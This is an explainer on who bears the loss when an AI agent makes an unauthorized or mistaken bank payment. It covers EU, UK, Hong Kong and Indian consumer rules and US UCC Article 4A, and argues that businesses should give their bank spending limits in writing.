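In the EU, a bank must refund an unauthorized payment, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card or login. The UK cap is £35, and Hong Kong's code of banking practice caps the loss on a lost credit card at HK$500. These caps don't apply if the customer authorized the payment or acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under EU law, a bank that sends money to the account number it was given has generally carried out the payment correctly, even if the number was wrong.

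Customers who share a login can lose their protection. The Reserve Bank of India's 2017 rules gave sharing payment credentials as an example of negligence, and made the customer bear the whole loss until they reported it. The same reasoning could apply to a customer who gives an agent a login.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster deceives them into authorizing a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. It is unclear whether a customer qualifies when the fraudster deceived only the agent, for example with a forged email that the customer never saw.

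### Why a business should give its bank the limit in writing

US business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Under Article 4A, where a limit is placed matters a great deal.

Suppose a company's limit is $20,000 a day, and an attacker steals the agent's banking credentials and sends $60,000. Every order passes the bank's security procedure, which the company agreed to. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss, even though it never authorized the payments.

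The bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer that restricts which orders it may accept. The official comments give two examples, a maximum amount and a list of approved payees. If the company had given its bank the $20,000 limit in writing, the bank would have violated that instruction by accepting the $40,000 above the limit, and would probably bear that part of the loss. If the limit existed only in the company's own software, the company would probably bear all $60,000. The company can shift the loss to the bank if it proves that the attacker did not get in through its staff or any source it controlled, but this is hard to do when the credentials came from its own agent.

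The bank must receive the instruction in time to act on it, and the bank can decline to offer such a restriction. If the bank agrees, the company's own software should apply a limit no higher than the bank's, so that ordinary payments rarely reach the bank's limit.

A payment by the company's own faulty agent is different, because the company gave the agent the power to send it. If the agent pays the forged freight account, the company will normally bear the loss, and its claim is against the thief. Article 4A offers some relief for errors in the order itself, such as sending $50,000 instead of $5,000 or sending the same order twice. The company doesn't owe the excess or the duplicate if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting such errors, it followed that procedure, and the bank would have caught the error had it followed the procedure too. A company that lets agents release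 payments can ask its bank to include duplicate checks and amount limits in the agreed procedure, and can keep records to prove that its own software followed it.
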